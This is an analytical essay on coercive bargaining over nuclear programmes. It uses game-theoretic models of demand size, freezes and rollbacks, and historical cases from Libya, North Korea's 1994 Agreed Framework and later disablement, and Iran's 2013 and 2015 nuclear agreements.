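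Partners can greatly affect whether enforcement is worthwhile. If several of them abandon the sanctions and *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.3, enforcing the freeze in the example brings only 17 and is no longer worthwhile. The political scientist Reid Pauly describes a coalition under similar strain in *They Will Laugh at Us*, a chapter on Libya. The UN had imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. By 1998 Russia, China, the Arab League and the Organisation of African Unity were pressing Washington to accept a compromise that Libya had offered, and the sanctions were at risk of collapsing. The United States and Britain proposed to lift the UN sanctions if Libya surrendered two suspects for trial in The Hague. Libya handed them over in April 1999.

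The limited aim held the coalition together long enough to succeed. But the demand was for Libya to hand people over, so a small rollback can apparently work as well as a freeze. The partners' support also ended once that aim was met. The UN suspended its sanctions, and Washington had to use its own to press Libya over its weapons programmes.

### Why a large demand can be more convincing

The target usually has to guess what the coercer wants, though the discussion so far has assumed that it roughly knows. The demand is one of its clues. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, argues that a large demand can be more convincing than a small one, because a coercer that makes one risks losing a compromise it could probably have had.

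Trager was responding to a result in Fearon's 1995 article on the causes of war. In one of Fearon's models, the coercer can demand anything without penalty, and the target learns nothing from the size of the demand. The target makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and can divide the disputed good as finely as it likes. If it knew exactly what the coercer would fight for, it would offer just enough to make the coercer indifferent between peace and war. The coercer therefore gains nothing by being believed and has no reason to be honest.

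Trager changes the bargaining so that both sides gain from avoiding war. The coercer makes its demand, the target chooses among three settlements, which could be no concession, a freeze and a rollback, and the coercer then decides whether to fight. One kind of coercer would never fight, another would fight unless it got at least a freeze, and a third would fight unless it got a rollback. To avoid war, one kind of target would concede a rollback, another would concede at most a freeze, and a third would concede nothing. Neither side knows which kind it is facing.

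Suppose the coercer that would never fight values a rollback at 10, a freeze at 6 and nothing at 0. Suppose also that 20% of targets would concede a rollback, 40% would concede only a freeze, and 40% would concede nothing. If the coercer demands a freeze, it has a 60% chance of getting 6, for an average of 3.6. If it bluffs and demands a rollback, it has a 20% chance of getting 10, for an average of 2. The middle group would have conceded a freeze, but they offer nothing because they believe the bluff and expect war unless they concede a rollback. This coercer therefore does better by demanding a freeze. Only a coercer that really would fight for a rollback demands one, so a target that faces this demand can be certain that the threat is real.

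A freeze demand reveals less about the coercer than a rollback demand because it can come from a coercer that would never fight or from one that would fight for a freeze. Suppose the target initially sees a 30% chance that the coercer would never fight, a 40% chance that it would fight for a freeze, and a 30% chance that it would fight for a rollback. A freeze demand rules out the last possibility, so the chance that the coercer would never fight rises to 30 in 70, or 43%. The threat is therefore 57% credible when the coercer demands a freeze and 100% credible when it demands a rollback. If a 57% risk of war is enough to worry targets, 60% of them still accept the freeze and only 20% accept the rollback, so in this model the smaller demand succeeds more often even though the threat behind it is less believable.

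The model depends on two conditions. A coercer that admits it would compromise must still get something from the deal that it prefers to war, and a larger demand must be more likely to fail even when the target believes the threat. When a target seems likely to give way completely, bluffing becomes worthwhile again. If 50% of targets would concede a rollback and another 30% a freeze, a coercer that would never fight gets 5 on average by demanding a rollback and 4.8 by demanding a freeze. It will therefore demand a rollback too, and that demand will no longer be evidence that a coercer would fight.

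Trager's best example comes from February 1991, when Iraq offered to leave Kuwait City in four days and all of Kuwait in 21. The United States demanded that it leave the city in two days and the country in seven, and threatened a ground offensive if it refused. The Iraqi army could not get its equipment out that quickly, and by then Washington wanted to weaken that army as well as free Kuwait. Iraq was much more likely to accept the slower timetable, so by refusing to settle for it, Washington gave Iraq good reason to think it would fight for the faster one. Iraq refused anyway, which shows that a believable threat may achieve little if the demand is too large.

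Most of the other examples are British diplomats' judgments about other governments. At the 1906 conference on Morocco, Germany insisted that France give up control of the Moroccan police. British and Russian officials concluded that Germany was more likely to hold out for everything it had asked for, because it was risking the collapse of the conference. Germany later made concessions on the police to keep the conference going. Such cases show that officials do reason this way, but a few selected examples can't show how often they are right.

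Trager's argument is compatible with the enforcement condition because the condition compares two demands by the same coercer, while Trager compares the coercers likely to make each demand. If sanctions have a 10% chance of producing a rollback, the coercer with *K* at 20 and *R* at 5 will enforce that demand only if it values success at more than 150. The target may conclude that it faces such a coercer, but that inference is sound only if a coercer has a lot to lose by bluffing. A coercer that can demand a rollback today and settle for a freeze next month loses little by trying, so the target can infer much less from its first demand.

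### Lowering a demand after a violation

After a violation, a coercer may well first demand that the target undo it and later demand only that the target stop. The target then has to work out why the coercer is asking for less. In Sechser's model, either of two quite different changes can lead the coercer to reduce its demand in this way.

In the model, the coercer chooses how much to demand without knowing whether the target is weak or tough. Because war follows automatically if the target refuses, the model can't be used to judge whether the coercer would carry out its threat, but it does show when a coercer should ask for less. Suppose the disputed good is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and war costs the coercer 10, a weak target 40 and a tough one 10. A weak target will give up to 90 to avoid war, and a tough one up to 60. The coercer can demand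 60 and be sure of getting it, or demand 90 and risk a war worth 40 to it on average.

If the coercer thinks there is a 50% chance that the target is tough, demanding 90 brings an average of 65, so it takes the risk. Now suppose it learns something that raises the chance to 70%. Demanding 90 would bring only 55, so it lowers its demand to 60. It is as ready to fight as before, but has a more realistic view of what the target will accept. Now suppose instead that its opinion of the target stays the same, but its own cost of war rises from 10 to 50. Demanding 90 would then bring 45, so it again lowers its demand to 60. In this case the coercer is asking for less because it has become weaker, and the target would be right to draw that conclusion.

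When the demand falls, the target can look for the reason in what else has changed. If the target has just finished a weapon or a plant, a rollback has become harder to get, which alone could explain why the coercer now asks for a freeze. If the programme has not changed but the coercer has lost an ally or its exporters are protesting, the retreat looks like weakness. Trager recounts a similar case from France in 1870. After Prussian forces captured Napoleon III, the French government told other powers which concessions it would make for peace. The British ambassador inferred that it would "yield almost anything that may be demanded" short of territory.

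It also matters whether the coercer keeps its threat when it lowers its demand. According to Pauly's *They Will Laugh at Us*, Washington stopped demanding Muammar Qaddafi's removal in the late 1990s but kept threatening to remove him if Libya refused its other demands. A coercer that reduces its threat along with its demand gives the target much less reason to think it is standing firm on the demands that remain.

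Asking for a compromise makes a threat a little less believable, even when the target is unlikely to concede more. In Trager's main result, nobody expects the target to make the largest concession, so coercers that would never fight also ask for the compromise, and asking for it looks a little weak. In a second possible outcome, it doesn't look weak, because only coercers that would fight for the compromise ask for it. Those unwilling to fight make the largest demand instead, because the target seems likely enough to concede everything that they take the risk. But Trager doubts that this outcome is common, because it requires the least determined coercers to be the most willing to take risks. It is an especially poor fit after a completed violation, when few people expect the violator to give everything back.

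Targets also learn to refuse when a coercer habitually retreats. In a version of Sechser's model with a possible second dispute, a weak target has a reason to reject a demand it would otherwise accept, because it gets easier terms next time if it passes for a tough one. In the example, if the second dispute is worth half as much as the first, the most a weak target will concede falls from 90 to 75. The second dispute is about something else, but a weak target should be at least as tempted to refuse when refusing might bring a smaller version of the same demand. A coercer that expects to end up with a freeze therefore has a good reason to ask for one at the start, although it gives up the chance that a weak target would accept a rollback.

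### Separate demands with separate penalties

A coercer can demand both a freeze and a rollback. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his study of coercion, Pauly argues that a coercer with several demands does better to attach each to a penalty that it can lift separately. Suppose the target loses 100 under a single set of sanctions that backs two demands, and would lose 30 by meeting each demand. If it meets only one, the sanctions stay and it has lost another 30 for nothing. Without changing the demands or the total penalty, the coercer could split the sanctions into two packages of 50 and tie one to each demand. The target would then lose 30 by meeting a demand but avoid a loss of 50.

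In the 1970s and 1980s, other governments pressed South Africa to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and abandon apartheid together. Pauly finds that its leaders refused to sign partly because they expected the sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons. In 1998, the United States and Britain separated their demands on Libya by tying UN sanctions to the Lockerbie suspects and American sanctions to Libya's weapons programmes, allowing Libya to settle Lockerbie first.

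Pauly distinguishes the effect of separating demands from the effect of asking for less. Separating demands helps because the target can see that a concession will end a particular punishment. Dropping a demand for regime change helps because no government will agree to its own removal, so there is nothing to bargain about until the coercer drops that demand. In *They Will Laugh at Us*, he attributes Libya's defiance before 1998 mainly to the size of the American demand, and its defiance afterwards to fear that it would be punished even if it complied.

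The Libyan case can't fully separate the effect of asking for less from the effect of separating the penalties, because the demands and the penalties changed at about the same time. In 1991 the United States and Britain made five demands over Lockerbie, including compensation and an admission of responsibility. Under the 1998 offer, Libya had only to hand over the two suspects for UN sanctions to be lifted. Its compliance in 1999 could owe as much to the shorter list as to the separate penalties. Separating the penalties also wasn't enough to end the nuclear programme. In late 2001 or early 2002 Libya paid the Pakistani dealer A. Q. Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, and it gave up the programme only in December 2003, after months of secret talks.

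A coercer could apply the same method to a freeze and a rollback. It might ban the target's oil exports until the plant stops, and keep its banks cut off until the existing stock of uranium is gone. The target could then accept the freeze and get some relief without agreeing to the rollback, and the coercer would not have to drop the larger demand. But each penalty would have to be severe enough to work alone, and the coercer would have to be willing to impose it. To succeed, the coercer would also have to deliver the relief it promised.

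The coercer must also resist adding demands as the target concedes. In 1941 the United States cut off oil to Japan, which got about 80% of its supply from America. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly writes that Japan offered significant concessions on 28 August, and that President Roosevelt answered on 3 September with two new conditions. Japan offered more the next day, and Washington ended the talks. The talks resumed in November, and Japan's ambassador was ready to comply, but Roosevelt then added ten further demands on 26 November. By then Japan's leaders had concluded that no concession would end the embargo.

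## What did the 1994 North Korean freeze stop, and what did it leave?

The October 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea combined a freeze with a rollback. North Korea would stop its plutonium programme within a month and dismantle it years later, receiving a reward at each step. The freeze lasted eight years, but North Korea never began the dismantling.

### How the crisis reached the brink of sanctions

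Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. To use it in a bomb, a state must separate it chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. North Korea had run a small reactor at Yongbyon since 1986 and had a reprocessing plant on the same site. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had joined in 1985, required it to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and admit the agency's inspectors.

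When IAEA inspectors first came in 1992, North Korea told them it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium. Froscher (2019), in *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, gives a former CIA analyst's account of what followed. The IAEA found inconsistencies in the declaration, and American satellite pictures showed what looked like camouflaged waste sites, where samples might reveal how much plutonium North Korea had made. The IAEA asked to inspect the sites, but North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal that June but kept restricting the inspectors.

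At first, the dispute was about a small amount of plutonium produced in the past. It became much more urgent in the spring of 1994, when North Korea shut down the reactor and began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for four or five bombs. The inspectors wanted to test whether these were the reactor's original rods, because a replacement load would mean that North Korea had already removed an earlier one. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea unloaded the fuel so hastily in May that the inspectors could not do the checks that might have settled the question.

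In June the Clinton administration announced that it would seek UN sanctions, and North Korea replied that sanctions would be an act of war. Litwak (2019), in *Nuclear Crises with North Korea and Iran*, writes that the administration had considered bombing Yongbyon but rejected the idea for fear of starting a general war. General Gary Luck, the commander of American forces in South Korea, warned that such a war would cause a million casualties and cost $1 trillion. Former President Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung. Carter reported that North Korea would freeze its programme, neither reprocessing the rods nor running the reactor, in return for high-level talks. Sanctions were still only a threat at that point, and the talks soon turned to large rewards, so it is hard to say whether the threat or the rewards mattered more to Pyongyang.

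### The terms of the Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. It sets out a sequence of exchanges (IAEA, *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994*, 1994).

| When | What North Korea would do | What it would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Within a month | Freeze its reactors and related plants, and let the IAEA monitor them | Heavy fuel oil, starting within three months |
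| While new reactors were under construction | Keep the freeze, and store the spent fuel without reprocessing it | Oil deliveries rising to 500,000 tons a year |
| When a "significant portion" of the new project was complete | Comply fully with IAEA safeguards, including checks on its original declaration | Key nuclear components for the new reactors |
| When the project was complete | Finish dismantling the old reactors and plants | Two light-water reactors, about 2,000 megawatts in all, with a target date of 2003 |

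The freeze covered five facilities: the small reactor, the reprocessing plant, a plant that made fuel, and two much larger reactors still under construction. Oil shipments were to replace the energy North Korea gave up by freezing its reactors. The two governments also promised to reduce barriers to trade, open offices in each other's capitals and eventually exchange ambassadors. The United States promised a formal assurance that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

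In return for closing its reactors, North Korea was to receive bigger ones. Critics in Congress pointed out that the new reactors would produce enough plutonium for 65 bombs a year. Albright and Higgins (2000), in *Setting the Record Straight about Plutonium Production in North Korea*, reply that North Korea could not easily have obtained this plutonium. Its reprocessing plant would have needed extensive modification to handle the new kind of fuel, and the supplier could demand that the spent fuel leave the country.

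The order of the steps gave each side something to hold back. North Korea did not have to destroy anything until the new reactors were nearly ready, so it could restart its old reactors if the United States stopped building. The United States would not deliver the parts that made the new reactors work until North Korea had accounted for its past nuclear activities.

But this meant that North Korea would not have to account for years for how much plutonium it had already separated, the question that had started the crisis. Froscher notes that the delay made the agreement appear to permit a continuing violation. The delay could also hold up construction. The IAEA estimated in 2000 that it would need three to four years to check North Korea's declaration, so if the checks began only when a significant portion of the project was complete, construction might have to stop and wait for them. Washington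 therefore pressed for an early start, but North Korea was not obliged to agree.

### What stopped

The freeze took effect on time. According to NTI's chronology, *US-DPRK Agreed Framework*, the IAEA confirmed on 28 November 1994 that the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel plant had stopped and that construction of the two larger reactors had ceased. Between 1996 and 2000, an American contractor sealed the 8,000 spent fuel rods in steel cans. North Korea made no more plutonium at these sites until 2003.

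The smallest estimate of what the freeze prevented counts only the reactor that already worked. It could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, or 48 kilograms over eight years. That figure is reasonable because the reactor made an estimated 10 to 15 kilograms in a little over two years after it restarted. The rods in storage held another 25 to 30 kilograms. So the freeze kept North Korea from having roughly 75 kilograms of separated plutonium by the end of 2002, enough for about a dozen bombs at 6 kilograms each.

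Estimates that include the unfinished reactors are much larger. They come from Albright and Higgins, a 2002 CIA paper, and Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, whose view appears in the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. Sokolski's *Beyond the Agreed Framework* (2002), which reprints the CIA paper, gives a more sceptical estimate.

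| Whose estimate | Output | When |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | About 275 kg of plutonium a year from the two large reactors | After several more years of construction |
| Albright and Higgins | 210 to 280 kg a year from all three reactors, enough for 40 to 55 bombs | From about 2000, had there been no freeze |
| Hubbard | As many as 100 bombs in all | By 2003, had there been no freeze |
| Sokolski | As many as 50 bombs a year | From late 2008, if North Korea ended the freeze in 2002 |

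These numbers are best read as upper limits. They are all based on the assumption that North Korea could have finished two large reactors. Albright and Higgins also assume, as does Hubbard, that it would have done so by about 2000, although its economy was collapsing in the 1990s. The bomb totals depend on North Korea being able to reprocess all the fuel. By Albright and Higgins's figures, the existing plant could separate 60 to 70 kilograms of plutonium a year, and a second line that was nearly finished would have doubled that. At their 5 kilograms per bomb, the two lines together could have supplied 24 to 28 bombs a year. Making more would have required expanding the plant further or building another.

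Sokolski concluded that keeping the freeze had little value in the short run because the large reactors were still about six years from completion. He took that figure from a 1999 congressional report and found it consistent with a reported CIA estimate of what North Korea would have produced without the freeze. But if the reactors still needed six years of work in 2002, that was largely because the freeze had halted their construction for eight years.

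North Korea did not finish the two half-built reactors after the freeze ended. The Congressional Research Service found no construction at either site after 2002, and by 2013 North Korea was dismantling the 50-megawatt reactor. Perhaps eight years of neglect had ruined the structures, or the government could not afford to complete them. The freeze was meant to be reversible, but the largest part of the programme never recovered from it.

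### What the freeze left in place

North Korea kept the plutonium it had separated before 1994, and nobody outside the country knew how much it had. The NRDC's *North Korea's Nuclear Program* gives a State Department estimate of 6 to 8 kilograms and a CIA estimate of 8 to 9, while some South Korean, Japanese and Russian analysts thought it could be as much as 24. These amounts would be enough for about one to four bombs.

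The inspectors could not narrow the range because in 1995 North Korea refused to let them measure the plutonium in the spent rods or in the liquid waste at the reprocessing plant. IAEA officials said they could never establish the country's nuclear history unless they examined the rods before storage. According to NTI's chronology, American officials preferred to seal the rods first and examine them four or five years later. They gave priority to keeping the fuel out of bombs, which left the agency knowing less about that history.

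The spent fuel rods also stayed in North Korea. The plan was to ship them out when nuclear components for the first new reactor began to arrive, but those components never came. Because the rods were near an intact reprocessing plant, North Korea could get material for several bombs within months of deciding to end the freeze.

The inspectors monitored particular buildings and had no general right to search the rest of the country. Checking that a known reactor is shut down is fairly easy, but showing that nobody is building another one underground is much harder. In 1998 American intelligence officials suspected that North Korea was doing this, and the Defense Intelligence Agency identified a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri as a copy of the Yongbyon plutonium plants. Washington had to negotiate for months for access, and by Froscher's account North Korea agreed in return for 400,000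 tons of food aid. In May 1999 an American team found no reactor and no reprocessing plant, and judged the site unsuitable for either.

In this case the suspicion was wrong, but the episode still damaged the agreement. It delayed the reactor project, led Washington to threaten to stop complying, and gave North Korea a reason to charge for access to an empty site. The clean inspection also provided no information about other places where the Americans hadn't thought to look.

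A state can also make bombs from highly enriched uranium, which it produces in centrifuges, and a centrifuge plant is easier to hide than a reactor. The Agreed Framework does not mention enrichment by name, but it requires North Korea to "consistently take steps" to implement its denuclearisation declaration with South Korea, in which both countries had promised not to possess enrichment plants. An enrichment plant would therefore have broken North Korea's commitments, but the freeze had no procedure for finding one.

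### How the agreement collapsed

By 1999 the US Department of Energy was reporting that North Korea was in the first stage of an enrichment programme with help from Pakistan. In 2002 the CIA concluded that the country was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

In October 2002, Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly told North Korea in Pyongyang that it must dismantle its secret nuclear weapons programme immediately, before any further engagement. Kerr (2002), in *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, reports Kelly's statement that the senior diplomat Kang Sok Ju admitted the programme existed. North Korea later denied this, and its foreign minister said Kang had claimed only that the country was entitled to such a programme. Froscher calls Kang's acknowledgement ambiguous.

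After that, each side stopped doing what it had promised:

- On 14 November, the consortium that supplied the oil and the new reactors announced an end to oil shipments.
- On 12 December, two days after the last delivery, North Korea said it would restart Yongbyon.
- On 22 December, it cut the IAEA's seals, and four days later it began loading fuel into the reactor.
- On 31 December, the inspectors left on North Korea's orders.
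- On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

By the end of June, North Korea said it had reprocessed all 8,000 rods. In about eight months, the dispute had moved from a uranium plant that might be ready in a few years to plutonium for several bombs. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

The choice of penalty made this outcome more likely. The oil was compensation for the reactor freeze, and a paragraph of the agreement explicitly linked the two. When the consortium stopped the oil to punish enrichment, North Korea cited that paragraph and ended the freeze. Pauly's advice about separate penalties is meant to avoid this problem. Washington could have suspended the new reactors or the improvement in relations while still supplying oil in return for the plutonium freeze. That would have been unpopular in Congress, which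 had resisted funding the oil for years, and it might not have stopped the enrichment. But North Korea would have lacked such a convenient reason to reopen Yongbyon.

### Was the freeze evaded or abandoned?

On one reading, North Korea never meant to give up the bomb and used the freeze as cover while it found another way to build one. Some evidence supports this. According to NTI's chronology, an American intelligence report predicted in March 1995 that North Korea would accept dismantlement only if it had secretly developed another source of bomb material. Sokolski argued in 2002 that uranium enrichment was making the freeze irrelevant, since it might give North Korea as many as 30 uranium bombs before 2009 even if Yongbyon stayed shut.

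The other reading is that the freeze worked on everything it covered and the Bush administration needlessly ended it. Litwak cites a former American official's complaint that the administration ended a freeze on a plutonium programme of known scope in order to confront a uranium programme of unknown scope. Litwak thinks the administration could have dealt with the violation within the agreement. Some officials had wanted to end the agreement anyway, and John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, later called the intelligence about the uranium programme "the hammer I had been looking for".

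Later evidence supports part of each reading. North Korea did have an enrichment programme, and in November 2010 it showed a plant to a visiting American delegation. The delegation's leader, the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, estimated that the plant held 2,000 centrifuges. American intelligence officials judged that nobody could have built it in less than 20 months without earlier work or outside help. The 2002 accusation was therefore right that North Korea was pursuing enrichment, but it probably exaggerated the speed. By 2007 the intelligence agencies had only moderate confidence that the effort was continuing. The plant Hecker saw could have made about 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year if North Korea had converted it to do so. That is less than the CIA had expected by the mid-2000s, although there may have been other plants that outsiders never saw.

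North Korea produced plutonium quickly once the freeze ended. The Congressional Research Service put its total production of separated plutonium at 30 to 50 kilograms, of which no more than 10 dated from before 1994, so at least two-thirds came after the freeze. From what is publicly known, ending the freeze added more to North Korea's arsenal over the next few years than the secret programme did.

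The second reading is therefore the stronger judgment on the 2002 decision, but it doesn't show that the freeze would otherwise have survived. Workers poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002, and the first reactor was unlikely to run before 2008, five years late. North Korea had threatened to end the freeze in 1995, 1997 and 1998, usually over delays in what it was owed. It still had its plants, so it could repeat the threat whenever it was dissatisfied. An analysis that Froscher cited had described the agreement as nearly defunct in 1999.

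Kelly's demand was also for a rollback. Washington could have first asked North Korea to halt the enrichment work and admit inspectors, which would have extended the freeze to uranium, but the administration did not try this. North Korea would have had to reveal where the equipment was, and it might have refused.

### The disablement of 2007 and 2008

After the 2006 test, the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea tried to get something firmer than a freeze. North Korea shut Yongbyon down again in July 2007, and in October it agreed to disable the reactor, the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant. American officials wanted enough disablement that a restart would take a year.

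The parties agreed on 11 steps, most of them modest. At the reprocessing plant, workers cut two of four steam lines and removed the drive mechanisms from the machines that cut up the fuel. At the fuel plant, they moved furnaces and lathes into storage. In June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower, the most visible step. The Congressional Research Service counts eight of the 11 steps as complete.

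North Korea slowed the work of disabling its nuclear facilities whenever it wanted to complain. In June 2008 it objected that it had completed 80% of the steps but received only 36% of the promised energy aid. That September, during a dispute over when Washington would remove it from a list of state sponsors of terrorism, North Korea took some of the equipment out of storage and threatened to resume reprocessing. Washington removed it from the list in October, and the equipment was back in storage by November.

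The talks then stalled over verification. North Korea had declared 37 kilograms of plutonium but would not let inspectors take the samples they needed to check the figure, much as it had refused in the 1990s. In April 2009 it expelled the monitors and said it had restarted reprocessing. It later announced that it had finished reprocessing all 8,000 rods from the reactor by the end of August. The disablement had taken 17 months. If the announcement is true, North Korea needed about four months to get the plant working and extract another 7 or 8 kilograms of plutonium, enough for roughly one bomb.

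North Korea resumed reprocessing quickly partly because workers had disabled only the front end of the reprocessing plant, where the fuel goes in, since the waste inside needed safe handling. It also helped that the slowest of the 11 disablement steps, moving the spent fuel from the reactor to a cooling pond, was one North Korea would have needed to take anyway to reprocess the fuel. By the time it expelled the monitors, about 6,400 of the 8,000 rods were in the pond.

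Hecker thought North Korea could restart the reactor in about six months without foreign parts, and the loss of the cooling tower would not have prevented that for long. But the reactor stayed shut, and North Korea did not announce a restart until April 2013, almost six years after the shutdown.

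## What did Iran freeze and what did it undo, from 2013 to 2026?

Iran's main route to a bomb was uranium. Its centrifuges raise the share of the isotope uranium-235, from 0.7% in natural uranium to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors or about 90% for a weapon. Most of the work comes early. By the standard formula for enrichment work, uranium at 3.67% has already had about two-thirds of the work it needs to reach 90%. At 20% it has had about nine-tenths, and at 60% about 98%. (These figures assume that the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235.)

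From 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment. Iran refused, and it did not accept a mutual freeze that six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) offered in 2008. By 2013 it had gone from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 and was enriching some uranium to 20%. The six powers then accepted less than a full suspension. Under the Joint Plan of Action, agreed with Iran in Geneva on 24 November 2013, Iran could continue enriching to 5% while the parties negotiated a final agreement.

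### The Joint Plan of Action, term by term

The plan took effect on 20 January 2014 for six months, and the parties could renew it. The table sorts Iran's main commitments from the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*. The findings come from IAEA reports up to May 2014, compiled in the association's *Understanding the Joint Plan of Action*.

| Iran's commitment | Freeze or rollback | What the IAEA had found by May 2014 |
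|---|---|---|
| Enrich nothing above 5% | Freeze | Production of 20% uranium stopped on 20 January |
| Dilute half of the 20% gas and turn the rest into oxide powder | Rollback | Stock of gas down from 209.1 kg to 38.4 kg |
| Turn newly enriched gas below 5% into oxide | Freeze, by capping the stock of gas | Stock up from about 7,600 kg to 8,475 kg, because the conversion plant was late |
| Natanz: add no centrifuges and start none of the idle ones | Freeze | 15,420 of the oldest model installed and about 9,200 running, as in November |
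| Fordow: run only four cascades, at up to 5%, and keep them unconnected | Mostly freeze | 696 centrifuges switched from 20% to 3.5% |
| Arak: do not start the reactor, make fuel for it or install the remaining parts | Freeze | No major part added, and fuel production halted at 11 of 150 assemblies |
| Make centrifuges only to replace broken ones | Freeze | Inspectors admitted to the workshops for the first time |
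| Let inspectors into Natanz and Fordow daily | Neither | Daily access, with cameras for the days between visits |

Natanz was Iran's main enrichment plant, and Fordow was a smaller one inside a mountain. Arak was an unfinished reactor whose spent fuel would have contained plutonium. A cascade is a group of centrifuges linked so that each stage enriches the uranium gas a little further.

The freeze at Natanz mattered even though the figures didn't change, because it kept Iran from starting centrifuges it had already installed. About 6,200 of the older centrifuges stood idle there, along with 1,008 of a more powerful model. In principle, Iran could have increased the number running by more than three-quarters by feeding gas into these idle machines.

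Iran's only large rollback was of its uranium gas enriched to 20%. It had 209.1 kilograms, less than the 240 to 250 kilograms that would have been enough for one weapon after further enrichment. Iran diluted half within three months, as agreed, which took that uranium from about nine-tenths of the way to weapons grade back to about two-thirds. It converted the rest to oxide, and in July the IAEA confirmed that none of the stock remained as 20% gas. The oxide was still enriched to 20%, and Iran could have turned it back into gas. But Iran promised not to build the equipment to do so, and by some experts' estimates it would have lost up to 30% of the material in the conversion.

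Iran also kept the diluted uranium, which went into its stock of low-enriched gas and was one reason that stock grew in early 2014. Iran had said its plant for converting low-enriched gas would open in December 2013, but it didn't finish building the plant until May 2014. It said it could still catch up by July.

Research was the largest gap in the freeze. Iran went on testing advanced centrifuges at Natanz, and within two weeks of the Geneva agreement it told the IAEA that it would test a new model, the IR-8. The agreement allowed "current" research practices, but what counted as current could be disputed. In November 2014 the IAEA reported that Iran had for the first time fed gas into a single IR-5, another advanced centrifuge. The United States complained, and Iran stopped, though it denied breaking the agreement.

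### What the six powers paid

Iran received $4.2 billion of its own oil revenue, which sanctions had trapped in foreign banks. The United States and the European Union suspended sanctions on petrochemicals and precious metals. The United States also suspended sanctions on Iran's car industry and licensed spare parts for its airliners. The six powers promised not to impose new nuclear-related sanctions. The White House valued the package at about $7 billion. At the time, Iran could not use most of its roughly $100 billion in foreign exchange holdings.

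The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place. Iran could keep selling about 1 million barrels of oil a day to six existing customers, roughly a third of its exports in mid-2011 according to the Arms Control Association. The United States stopped requiring those customers to cut their purchases each time it renewed their exemptions. The coercers therefore froze their oil pressure at its November 2013 level, much as Iran froze its centrifuges.

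Both sides could quickly reverse most of what they had done. Iran could reopen valves, and Washington could reimpose the suspended sanctions. The exceptions were the $4.2 billion, which Washington could not get back, and the diluted 20% uranium, which Iran could not recover without enriching it again. The agreement linked these two by making some of the cash instalments depend on Iran completing the dilution. This was sensible because neither side had to make its permanent concession in return for something the other could quickly take back.

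Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the agreement a "historic mistake" and complained, correctly, that Iran would not take apart a single centrifuge. The interim plan eliminated Iran's stock of uranium gas enriched to 20% but left nearly all its capacity to make more. In April 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry said that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in about two months.

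The Obama administration replied that the plan stopped Iran from advancing while the parties negotiated. This is a strong argument, because the parties did not reach a final agreement until July 2015 and kept extending the interim terms, with more cash instalments, until January 2016. Without a freeze, Iran could have spent two years installing centrifuges and finishing the Arak reactor. Iran had refused the larger demand, to suspend all enrichment, since 2006, and its programme had grown much larger in that time.

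The demand was smaller by 2013, but other conditions had changed too. The European Union had stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, American sanctions had become much harsher, and Iranians had just elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek a deal. So Iran might have refused the same offer in 2009.

### How the 2015 agreement turned the freeze into a rollback

The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 14 July 2015, required Iran to give up most of what the interim plan had let it keep. Sanctions relief began in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps.

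| | Before | Under the agreement | How long the limit would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | About 19,000 | 6,104 | 10 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 9,000 to 10,000 | 5,060, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Low-enriched uranium | More than 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment | 5% (20% until January 2014) | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Time to make material for one bomb, by American estimates | 2 to 3 months | About a year | At least 10 years |

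Some of these steps came closer to disabling equipment than destroying it. Iran moved about 13,000 centrifuges into storage at Natanz under IAEA seal, where it could draw on them for spares. At Arak it removed the reactor's core and filled it with concrete. On 28 December 2015 a ship left for Russia with more than 11,000 kilograms of Iran's low-enriched uranium, and Iran received natural uranium in exchange.

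The agreement required a rollback, then a long freeze at the lower level. Even if everyone had kept to it, the cap on centrifuges would have expired in January 2026. Critics objected that Iran only had to wait, but the time limits may also be why Iran accepted such large cuts. In the model of the target's choice, the target loses much less from a rollback if it may later resume, and Iran kept a working plant, its engineers and the prospect of expanding again. The other governments also accepted that Iran would enrich uranium, after the Security Council had spent years demanding that it stop.

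### The twelve demands of 2018

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. Two weeks later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced twelve demands. Three were nuclear: a full account of past weapons work, an end to enrichment and to the heavy-water reactor, and access for inspectors anywhere in the country. The other nine covered missiles, detained foreigners, threats to neighbours, and Iran's forces and allies from Lebanon to Afghanistan. Pompeo offered full diplomatic relations and an end to sanctions if Iran changed course on all of these.

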